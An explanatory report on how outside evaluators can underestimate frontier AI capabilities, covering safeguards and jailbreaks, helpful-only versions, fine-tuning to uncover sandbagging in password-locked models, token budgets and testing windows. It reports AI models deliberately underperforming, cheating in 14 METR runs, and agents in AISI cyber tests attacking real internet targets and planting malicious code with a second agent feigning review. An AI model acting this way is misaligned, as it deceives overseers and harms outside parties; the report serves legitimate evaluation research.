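These counts depend on recognising refusals, which is difficult when a model answers but holds something back. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of one check. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of that model, including some from a helpful-only snapshot, and had another Claude model grade each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. An outsider can run the same check on its own logs, but without a helpful-only version it cannot see what the model would have written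 if it had not held back.

### What developers test themselves

Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic turned those safeguards off to measure the model's cyber capability. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits, Mythos 5.1 demonstrated an average of 11.8 of the 16 capabilities the benchmark tests.

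Mythos 5.1 was less suitable for biology evaluations because refusals tended to lower its results in expert red-teaming, in trials of how much it helps people, and in automated tests involving known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Refusal training remains in the weights when a classifier is off, which probably explains why looser safeguards weren't enough.

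When a score is near a threshold, a few refusals can change which side it falls on. For example, Anthropic reports a score of 0.81 on one of the two long virology tasks in that set, and considers anything above 0.80 notable.

### The same tasks with and without safeguards

In OpenAI's tests on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak. With blocking off, it solved 83.0% using the best universal jailbreak OpenAI's automated search had found, so the jailbreak itself barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards in place at the start of OpenAI's internal testing, the model solved 10.0% using the same jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved 0%.

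The safeguards therefore caused the entire difference between 0% and 83%. The 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about, so a skilled outsider might do better. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its own testing of Sol, often within hours, and these jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public benchmarks.

An evaluator could in principle use a jailbreak like that to measure capability without special access to the model. But unlike ordinary customers, AISI could read the safety monitor's chain of thought and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and see the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI also worked to fix each jailbreak AISI reported, so an evaluator can't rely on the same one working later.

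A tester can learn little about a model's ability from its refusals. In Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns, a tester who saw only refusals could not have told Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 apart. The fully trained Opus 5 refused to run a campaign, and its helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run one on its own, according to Anthropic. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier, although Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test looked saturated and used simulated people.

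Safeguards can also hide progress from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests without safeguards, but the two performed about equally with them. The effect could be larger for OpenAI's models, because Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. In AISI's tests, Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Someone testing the public versions might well have seen Sol score lower than GPT-5.5.

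### Who received which version in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The evaluators in this table include several of the best-connected organisations, so they probably had better access than is typical.

| Evaluator and subject | Version tested | Account from |
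|---|---|---|
| Expert panels, Claude Mythos 5.1, biology and chemistry | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Anthropic |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | Two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version, with biological content filters off | OpenAI |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, software tasks | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1, AI research | Mythos 5.1, before release | Anthropic |
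| AISI, seven models, simulated networks | Developers' cyber classifiers off | AISI |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra, scope simulation | Cyber classifiers off | Help Net Security |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol, safeguard testing | Safeguards on, with inside information about them | OpenAI |
| AISI and CAISI, American models compared with Kimi K3 | System-level safeguards off | The two institutes |
| Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol, safeguard setting not specified | OpenAI |
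| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The public model, with downloadable weights | CAISI |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra, puzzle games | The standard model, through API features open to all developers | ARC Prize |

Only the model in the first row is clearly helpful-only, and the experts who used it were taking part in Anthropic's own assessment. Some of them were Anthropic staff. In some cases, Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training.

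METR's summary doesn't define "railfree". SecureBio's tests suggest that the term means more than switching off content filters, because the filters were off throughout the assessment and OpenAI still lists the railfree version separately. Railfree may involve less refusal training, but treating it as another name for helpful-only would be a guess.

The Irregular row shows a common weakness in reporting. In its account of those tests, OpenAI says they used the company's own harness but doesn't say whether the safeguards were on. For a cyber test, the safeguards could easily matter more than the harness.

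Having a model that does not refuse matters less when the tasks are harmless. METR gave Mythos 5.1 work such as speeding up the training of a small language model, which is unlikely to set off a biology or cyber classifier.

With the filters off, a developer and a third-party evaluator can get very similar results even on a dangerous subject. SecureBio's best score for GPT-5.6 on its Virology Capabilities Test was 53.5%. OpenAI got 55.5% for Sol on 350 virology questions supplied by SecureBio, which appear to be the same test or a close variant. With 350 questions, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

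### The risk of handing over such a model

Developers have reasons to restrict helpful-only models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack, but they consider the risks manageable. A developer can offer the model through an API without sharing its weights, limit who uses it, and log what they do.

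Testing a model that does not refuse also risks accidents. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, with the cyber classifiers off. The models had internet access because a human attacker would have it. Some agents started attacking real targets. One tried to slip malicious instructions into a software project by proposing a change to its code, then used a second agent that pretended to have reviewed the change. The software developer Simon Willison found this entirely unsurprising given those settings. Most of the reported incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

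The open internet connection was probably the more important mistake, since an agent without one could not have reached those targets whatever its classifiers allowed. AISI could have blocked the connection and still used the unrestricted models, though the test would have been less realistic. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

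### What a helpful-only score leaves out

Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier point in training than the released model. Any difference between their scores therefore reflects both refusals and the later training, which could have raised or lowered the model's ability.

Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, though it doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions. Expert reviewers found that the model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as real doses, and overstated what its designs could do. Anthropic also saw some of these problems in the finished Mythos 5.1, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the test understates how useful the finished model would be to someone who got past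 its safeguards.

An evaluator with both versions could run them on harmless tasks that neither refuses, such as ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, to look for such differences. If the scores match, refusals are the most likely explanation for a gap on the dangerous tasks. If they don't, the helpful-only score needs a wider margin of error.

Even a perfect helpful-only score would describe the product poorly. Mythos 5.1 is the strongest cyber model Anthropic had released, yet a member of the public who asks Fable 5.1 for help with cyber tasks gets roughly the help Opus 4.8 could give. How much more a determined attacker could get depends on the safeguards.

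## What can fine-tuning reveal that prompting through a harness cannot?

A model that never refuses may still have skills that none of an evaluator's prompts bring out. Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal them because it changes the model's weights and not just its input. In several experiments on models built to hide a skill, training on a single correct example restored most or all of the hidden performance. The method is less reliable on multiple-choice tests and when good examples are scarce, and it can teach a model something new. A developer can fine-tune any of its own models, but an outsider needs open weights or the developer's permission, and a shared harness can't provide either.

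### Bringing out a skill or teaching one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get those answers, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. An evaluator who doesn't know which prompt would work can miss a capability that the model possesses.

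Under this definition, an evaluator can rarely prove by prompting that a model lacks a skill, because a prompt nobody has tried might work. A better harness can search through more prompts, but it still only changes the model's input.

The simplest kind of fine-tuning trains a model on correct solutions. If the model already has a skill, a small adjustment to the weights may be enough to make it use that skill, while teaching it a new one usually takes far more training. The most common control is therefore to train on very few examples. If one worked solution raises the score on a hundred different problems, the model probably already had the skill to solve many of them.

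The control fails when one example contains the answer to the whole test. In an experiment by the UK's AISI, a single winning game of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, including those of models with no hidden ability. The opponent always made the same moves, so a model only had to repeat the game it had seen.

Evaluators can also train on deliberately weak examples. If the model ends up better than the system that wrote them, the extra skill can't have come from the examples. Training on an unrelated task works similarly, since a coding exercise is unlikely to teach a model biology. Finally, evaluators can give the same training to a model known to be honest, to see how much the training improves an ordinary model.

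### Models with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues needed models whose true ability they knew. They trained each one to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so they could calculate how much of the hidden performance a method recovered without it:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

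The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on programming problems, competition mathematics, explanations of bugs in code, and MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less information than a full solution.

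When the fine-tuning examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models surpassed Llama-7B but often remained far below their own true level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude. Even an evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune a model can therefore underestimate its abilities if the examples are poor.

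Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked did little, so an evaluator who happens to pick tasks where the model isn't hiding anything may learn nothing about the rest.

When no good examples exist but someone can mark answers right or wrong, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining bugs. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked models imitated such a weak model that they rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

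This study provides little evidence about whether prompting could have achieved the same result, because Greenblatt and colleagues had made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts. Later researchers compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly.

### When prompting did better

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) combined password-locking with circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts the model's internal processing of the locked material. On a code-generation task, fine-tuning recovered the locked capability, but prompting did not, according to the summary in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026).

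Fine-tuning doesn't always beat prompting, though. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested Mistral models of both kinds from that study, along with four ordinary models that they instructed to underperform. They tried two prompting methods, showing the model five worked examples and writing the first words of its answer for it. They also tried two fine-tuning methods, training the whole model and training a small add-on. The table gives the better score from each pair of methods.

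| Model | Why it underperforms | Best prompting score (%) | Best fine-tuning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Instructions | 30.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Instructions | 73.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instructions | 51.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instructions | 27.8 | 74.5 |
| Mistral base | Password lock | 57.8 | 39.2 |
| Mistral instruct | Password lock | 51.4 | 21.5 |
| Mistral base | Circuit breaking | 60.8 | 58.4 |
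| Mistral instruct | Circuit breaking | 28.1 | 34.0 |

The first four scores are from MMLU and the last four from a separate evaluation, so scores are comparable only within a row. Fine-tuning was clearly better for three of the four instructed models but clearly worse for both password-locked ones.

A shortage of examples may explain those two failures, given how many Greenblatt and colleagues needed for MMLU. The results also varied widely between runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues trained the whole password-locked base model five times, the average score was 28.2%, with a spread of about 17 points. An evaluator who fine-tuned once and saw little improvement could easily have concluded that the model had no hidden capabilities.

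Access to the weights also allowed a more targeted method, which trains a few internal components that behave differently when the model underperforms. With this method, the password-locked instruct model scored 51.6%, about the same as its best score with prompting.

The instructed models also illustrate the unrelated-task control. Full fine-tuning on only MMLU examples raised Mistral-24B's score from 16.5% to 86.1% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. A small set of MMLU questions couldn't have taught it that much science.

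Unrelated training can also lower a model's performance. Finke and colleagues found that it restored some withheld answers in models that resisted prompting, but more than halved the original model's success rate on the same task. A model built to resist such training did so when the amount was small.

### AISI's auditing game

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at AISI in which the evaluators did not know. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a "blue team" had to identify which ones.

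Both underperforming models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The red team trained one, Cedar, to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on many kinds of task unless it received a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and cleared Cedar, which had gained less from prompt changes than some of the honest models. Different models responded to different prompts, so the blue team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

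The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer, written by a stronger model, raised Cedar above its password-unlocked score on every task where the team tried it. The team now identified Cedar correctly, but it ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking exercises. It classified only two of the five models correctly in this phase.

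AISI finished that experiment after the game. Training on one example raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, while the password raised it by 13. An evaluator who took the whole gain as a measure of sandbagging would have overstated the sandbagging almost threefold. The other 22 points could come from something Oak learned from the example, or from fixing ordinary under-elicitation, such as clumsy use of tools, that the password didn't correct. The blue team's procedure probably inflated the gain too, because it involved training for many rounds and keeping the version that scored highest on the evaluation itself.

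Fine-tuning also improved honest models. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond from a single example, and the blue team still suspected it. So fine-tuning was better at removing underperformance than at identifying which models were underperforming on purpose. Removing it is enough for a capability claim, because the evaluator wants to know what the model can do, not why it underperformed.

Two other kinds of training did not reliably raise hacking scores. Training Cedar on a GPQA question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but unrelated training had no such effect on Oak. Training Oak on a general reasoning task raised its reasoning score by 7 points and left its hacking score unchanged. A model that hides only its most dangerous skill could therefore look honest if evaluators train it only on safer tasks.

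The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most evaluations fell too, and neither Cedar nor Oak showed any improvement. Earlier researchers had more success with this approach, perhaps because they used training examples closer to the tests. This failure is a reason for caution about helpful-only models, since a model can stop refusing and still underperform without any obvious sign.

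Access to the models' internals gave the blue team another kind of evidence. Probes for signs of deception in the activations gave consistently high readings for Cedar. But the red team had also trained some models to use odd phrasing, such as double negatives, which caused false positives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. A service that only lets an evaluator submit training examples and query the resulting model wouldn't provide this evidence.

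Taylor and colleagues caution that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Such a model might answer well whenever it recognised training and underperform elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it might avoid good answers so consistently that there were none to reward. Fine-tuning is also difficult for long research tasks, because evaluators may have no ideal solution to train on. Training a reasoning model on another model's work can also disrupt its normal reasoning.

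### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that releases a model's weights has to consider what other people might train the model to do. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

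On one set of long-form biology questions, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts. An outsider running the ordinary model through the same harness would have recorded the zero. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement across their biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability, so the tests measured the combined effect of eliciting existing abilities and teaching new ones.

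The fine-tuned model still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat a helpful-only version of o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

Majority voting didn't raise the fine-tuned model's score on the two biology tests where OpenAI tried it, so at least on those tests, using more compute at test time did not substitute for training.

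OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models, which it did not fine-tune. That probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is a reasonable way for a safety test to err. The comparison covers only models available in mid-2025.

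Outsiders can repeat this test because the original weights are public. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions, so outsiders would have to do the training themselves, and few have OpenAI's training software or a budget of that size. They couldn't fine-tune a closed model such as o3 without OpenAI's permission.

### Does it matter if users cannot fine-tune?

If customers can only query a model, its developer could object that fine-tuning measures a danger that doesn't exist. The definition of possessing a capability supports this objection, because it includes what someone could get from the model by prompting and excludes what only training would add. If heavy training teaches the model a skill that no prompt could bring out, the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can do with it.

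The objection assumes that the weights stay with the developer. A thief who copied them could fine-tune the model without restrictions, and the attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss plausibly represents this thief too. Evaluators should worry about this more when the developer protects the weights less well.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, training the model on their own servers with examples that customers supply. Charnock and colleagues give GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure as an example, and consider fine-tuning access especially valuable to evaluators when customers can modify a model. In that case, the most relevant test is to fine-tune the model through the service customers use, including any screening of the examples. An evaluator can do this as a paying customer.

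Neither reply does much to justify fine-tuning a well-protected model that nobody outside the company can train. The risk of sandbagging is a stronger reason to fine-tune such a model, because a model that hides a skill during a test could use it later without anyone fine-tuning it. The evaluator is then fine-tuning to measure what the model can already do, not to imitate an attacker, and should keep the training light enough to avoid teaching the model much.

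The strength of this argument depends on whether models sandbag in practice. Niyigaba and colleagues cite earlier work in which models deliberately underperformed in constructed situations without being explicitly told to. Taylor and colleagues think today's models may be unlikely to escape basic monitoring. But they warn that developers could cause hidden underperformance by accident, for example by training away open refusals and leaving subtler ones in place. The case for fine-tuning is strongest when a low score would justify weaker safeguards and the evaluator has no other good way to check that score.

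### Who has been allowed to fine-tune closed models?

It is unclear which outside evaluators, if any, have been allowed to fine-tune a closed frontier model on examples they chose. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often restrict evaluators to black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading the output, sometimes with the chain of thought. They classify access to a helpful-only model as black-box too, but unfiltered fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, the next level up.

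In 2026, METR, SecureBio and AISI received special versions with looser safeguards, but permission to query such a version doesn't imply permission to train it. An evaluator may also have had permission to train a model without mentioning it in its report. Brundage and colleagues observe that access to non-public information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

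As with helpful-only models, a developer could offer fine-tuning through an API without sharing the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that this would add some risks, because the training examples, or any method the evaluator discovered for getting past the model's safeguards, could help someone misuse the model if they leaked.

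## How much do testing time, token budget and staff effort matter?

An outside evaluator with the right version of a model can still score it lower than the developer did because the evaluator has too few tokens, too few staff or too little time. The evidence is strongest for tokens. On simulated networks built by the UK's AISI, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved models' performance at cyberattacks by up to 59%. More staff effort has also coincided with large gains, but usually alongside other changes. Evaluators often get only days or a few weeks before a model's release, and there is very little direct evidence of how their results would change with more time. A shared harness can set the same limits for both sides, but the outside evaluator still needs enough money and time to use them.

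### Token budgets

The 59% figure comes from the account of AISI's tests in OpenAI's playbook, which also reports that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. In one of AISI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol usually completed the 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so a model can improve on this test by getting further into the attack without finishing it. AISI had fewer runs above 10 million tokens, so its results above that budget are less certain.

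AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and the security company Irregular found a similar pattern on their private cyber tasks. They tested models released through November 2025, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. AISI used compaction in these runs, and a harness without it might waste much of a larger budget.

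In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. To show what this could mean for a risk assessment, AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a tenfold increase in budget adds about 18 points. A developer who allowed 100 million tokens would score that much higher than an outsider who allowed 10 million, even with the same model, harness and tasks, and would need a billion tokens to gain another 18 points.

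A score from a limited budget is a lower bound because the test counts every unfinished attempt as a failure. Let T be the number of tokens an attempt needs to succeed, with T infinite if it never would. The expected score at budget b is

F(b) = P(T ≤ b).

F can't fall as b grows, because more tokens don't undo an attempt that has already succeeded. If F is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model's limit is above the measured score. If F has stayed level over a wide range of budgets, the evaluator has probably found the limit for that harness, though a better harness might raise it. This assumes that the successes are genuine and that the model works the same way whatever its token budget. The second assumption isn't always true, since METR reminds models to submit their work when they are about to run out of tokens, and some scores jump at that point.

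Larger budgets helped much less in METR's tests, which consist mostly of software tasks. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that its own finding may not hold for all software engineering. The results may differ because a model attacking a network can often tell whether a step has worked, so it can keep trying until one does. The METR test is also almost a year old, and newer models may make better use of long sessions.

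METR needed 32 million tokens partly because OpenAI's Responses API had no setting for requesting several replies at once, which made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. Two testers with equal token budgets can therefore get different amounts of work out of a model if they use different APIs.

One long attempt is affordable. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular paid less than $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the harder ones, and nearly $100 for a few. The total becomes large when an evaluator runs many tasks many times each.

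### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task. The chance that a tester sees at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

The table also gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate when a tester sees no successes. The cost is based on $10 per attempt.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing at least one success | Highest rate not ruled out after no successes | Cost per task |
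|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 63% | $30 |
| 6 | 26% | 39% | $60 |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | $100 |
| 50 | 92% | 6% | $500 |

An outsider who makes three attempts at a task will probably see only failures, while a developer who makes fifty will almost certainly see a success. They could then publish opposite conclusions about whether the model can do the task, even though they used the same code and model. The outsider's three failures would be weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a success rate of more than half.

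The number of attempts doesn't bias an average score in the same way. Over many repetitions of the experiment, both testers' scores would average 5%, but the outsider's would vary much more. So when two sides disagree, it is worth checking whether one reported the average success rate and the other the share of tasks solved at least once.

The 92% also depends on every task having a 5% success rate. If half the tasks had a 10% rate and the other half were impossible, the average would still be 5%, but fifty attempts would solve only about half of the tasks. Real results have some of this unevenness. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help most on the tasks with mixed results,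 although a task that a model fails in all of a handful of runs may still have a low but nonzero success rate.

A low success rate can still matter to an attacker who can afford to keep trying. Irregular therefore proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, the cost per success is $200. OpenAI also recommends that evaluators consider this measure, because a 5% success rate sounds much less worrying than a successful attack for $200.

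Cost per success can also help an evaluator decide when to stop an attempt. It is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the additional tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. For example, if attempts that cost $2 succeed 1% of the time, those that cost $10 succeed 10%, and those that cost $20 succeed 12%, the cost per success is $200, $100 and about $167, respectively. The $10 limit is the most economical, but the $20 limit comes closer to showing what the model can do.

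Even an evaluator with enough money may hit a rate limit, which caps how much a customer can use an API in a given period. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on the commercial version of a model may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. For example, 50 attempts at each of 100 tasks, at 50 million tokens per attempt, would use 250 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 10 million tokens a minute, that would take more than 17 days, while three attempts per task would take 25 hours. An outsider with a week of access would have to make fewer or shorter attempts, whereas the developer sets the rate limits and can exempt its own staff.

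### Staff effort

Finding the setup that suits a model also takes staff time. METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received about two to three engineer-weeks of this work. The other models used the same scaffolds with at most minor changes.

METR ran o1 with a scaffold called Triframe because the model seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. At each step, the model suggests six possible actions and rates each one twice, and Triframe carries out the action with the best average rating. METR developed its scaffolds on a separate set of tasks to avoid tailoring them to the test. It called its results a reasonable lower bound and acknowledged that some models might be somewhat more capable. Starace notes that METR did not run a controlled comparison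 to measure how much difference elicitation made.

Two scores from the same period give a rough idea of how much these factors matter. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and got about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the model scored 62.2%.

The 29-point difference does not reflect staff effort alone. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best public scaffolds often allowed more computing power or more tools, and many had prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating a bug and for writing test cases. The 62.2% is also the best result from a public leaderboard, so it reflects the work of many competing teams. A gap this large can also appear without weeks of tuning,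 since Starace found a 28-point gap just by switching between three scaffolds.

A small gap between scores with simple and tuned scaffolds doesn't show that tuning is unimportant. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 models would score 55% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best one. For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% and 87%. They thought the difference on Cybench was smaller because far fewer people had tried to raise scores on it. When only one evaluator has ever run a private test, nobody knows how much a determined effort would raise its scores.

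A developer can pass on some of what it has learned. The things OpenAI provided for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included a guide to setting up Codex, written for third-party assessors (METR, 2026). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this.

An evaluator's own scaffold sometimes does better than the developer's. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with the developer's scaffold, Codex, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes with METR's own. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but it still expected Codex to do significantly worse in a direct comparison. It suspected that Codex suits different kinds of work from those in METR's tests. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also did worse,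 and METR noted that it had put much less work into that one. Using Codex as the shared scaffold would therefore probably have lowered METR's score for the model.

Evaluators also need staff to check the results. In the same evaluation, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. METR's staff read the flagged runs and concluded that 14 were actual cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. A team without the staff to read them would have had to accept the higher figure or rely on the monitor, which was wrong about almost half of the runs it flagged.

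METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover every notable release. When it updated its list in May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A shortage of staff can therefore leave a model with no outside score to compare with the developer's.

### Old models in academic papers

University researchers often publish results for models that are well behind the best available. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of academic papers and found 18,574 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They compared the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

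In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points below the best model publicly available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

Many papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the larger figure, or researchers who report dates may be more careful to choose a current model. Either way, the typical paper doesn't test the best model available.

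Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers chose the models they did, although cost and access could be among the reasons. Their audit also leaves out papers that test only unreleased or in-house models, and it doesn't compare developers with contracted evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The 10.45 points therefore don't show how far those evaluators' scores fall below a developer's. They are more useful as a warning about academic papers that conclude "AI" can't do something, because the researchers and the developer may have tested models from different years.

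### How long evaluators get before release

METR has reported getting access to OpenAI's models between one and four weeks before release. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release and got access to GPT-5 four weeks before. Charnock and colleagues put the access period for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week in one place and one week in another.

| Model | Evaluator | Stated time |
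|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | One week before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | External evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5 | METR | Four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and AISI | One week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Three days of testing |

All of these models except Astra date from 2025. Reports from 2026 don't always state how long testers had access. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lists the versions and documents METR received but not how long it had them. Apollo had three days with Astra in September, which suggests that testing windows have not become reliably longer, though one case can't establish a trend.

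An evaluation like METR's typically takes at least one to two weeks, so three days is too short. METR's staff first connect to the model, fix problems with the API, and choose and adjust a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in the main test, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take about a day, but infrastructure failures and faulty tasks often force restarts. Afterwards, people review suspicious runs and check that the model had enough tokens.

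METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly a two-week testing period can be used up. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final version, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Two days later, on 14 November, it shared a preliminary report with OpenAI. With a one-week window, METR would have lost access before learning about the bug.

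Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They can run existing tests and try basic prompts, but they generally lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat runs that failed. An evaluator with a finished set of tasks and a working connection to the developer's API can still get a useful score in a week or two, but one that needs to write tasks for a new kind of risk probably can't, however good the shared code is.

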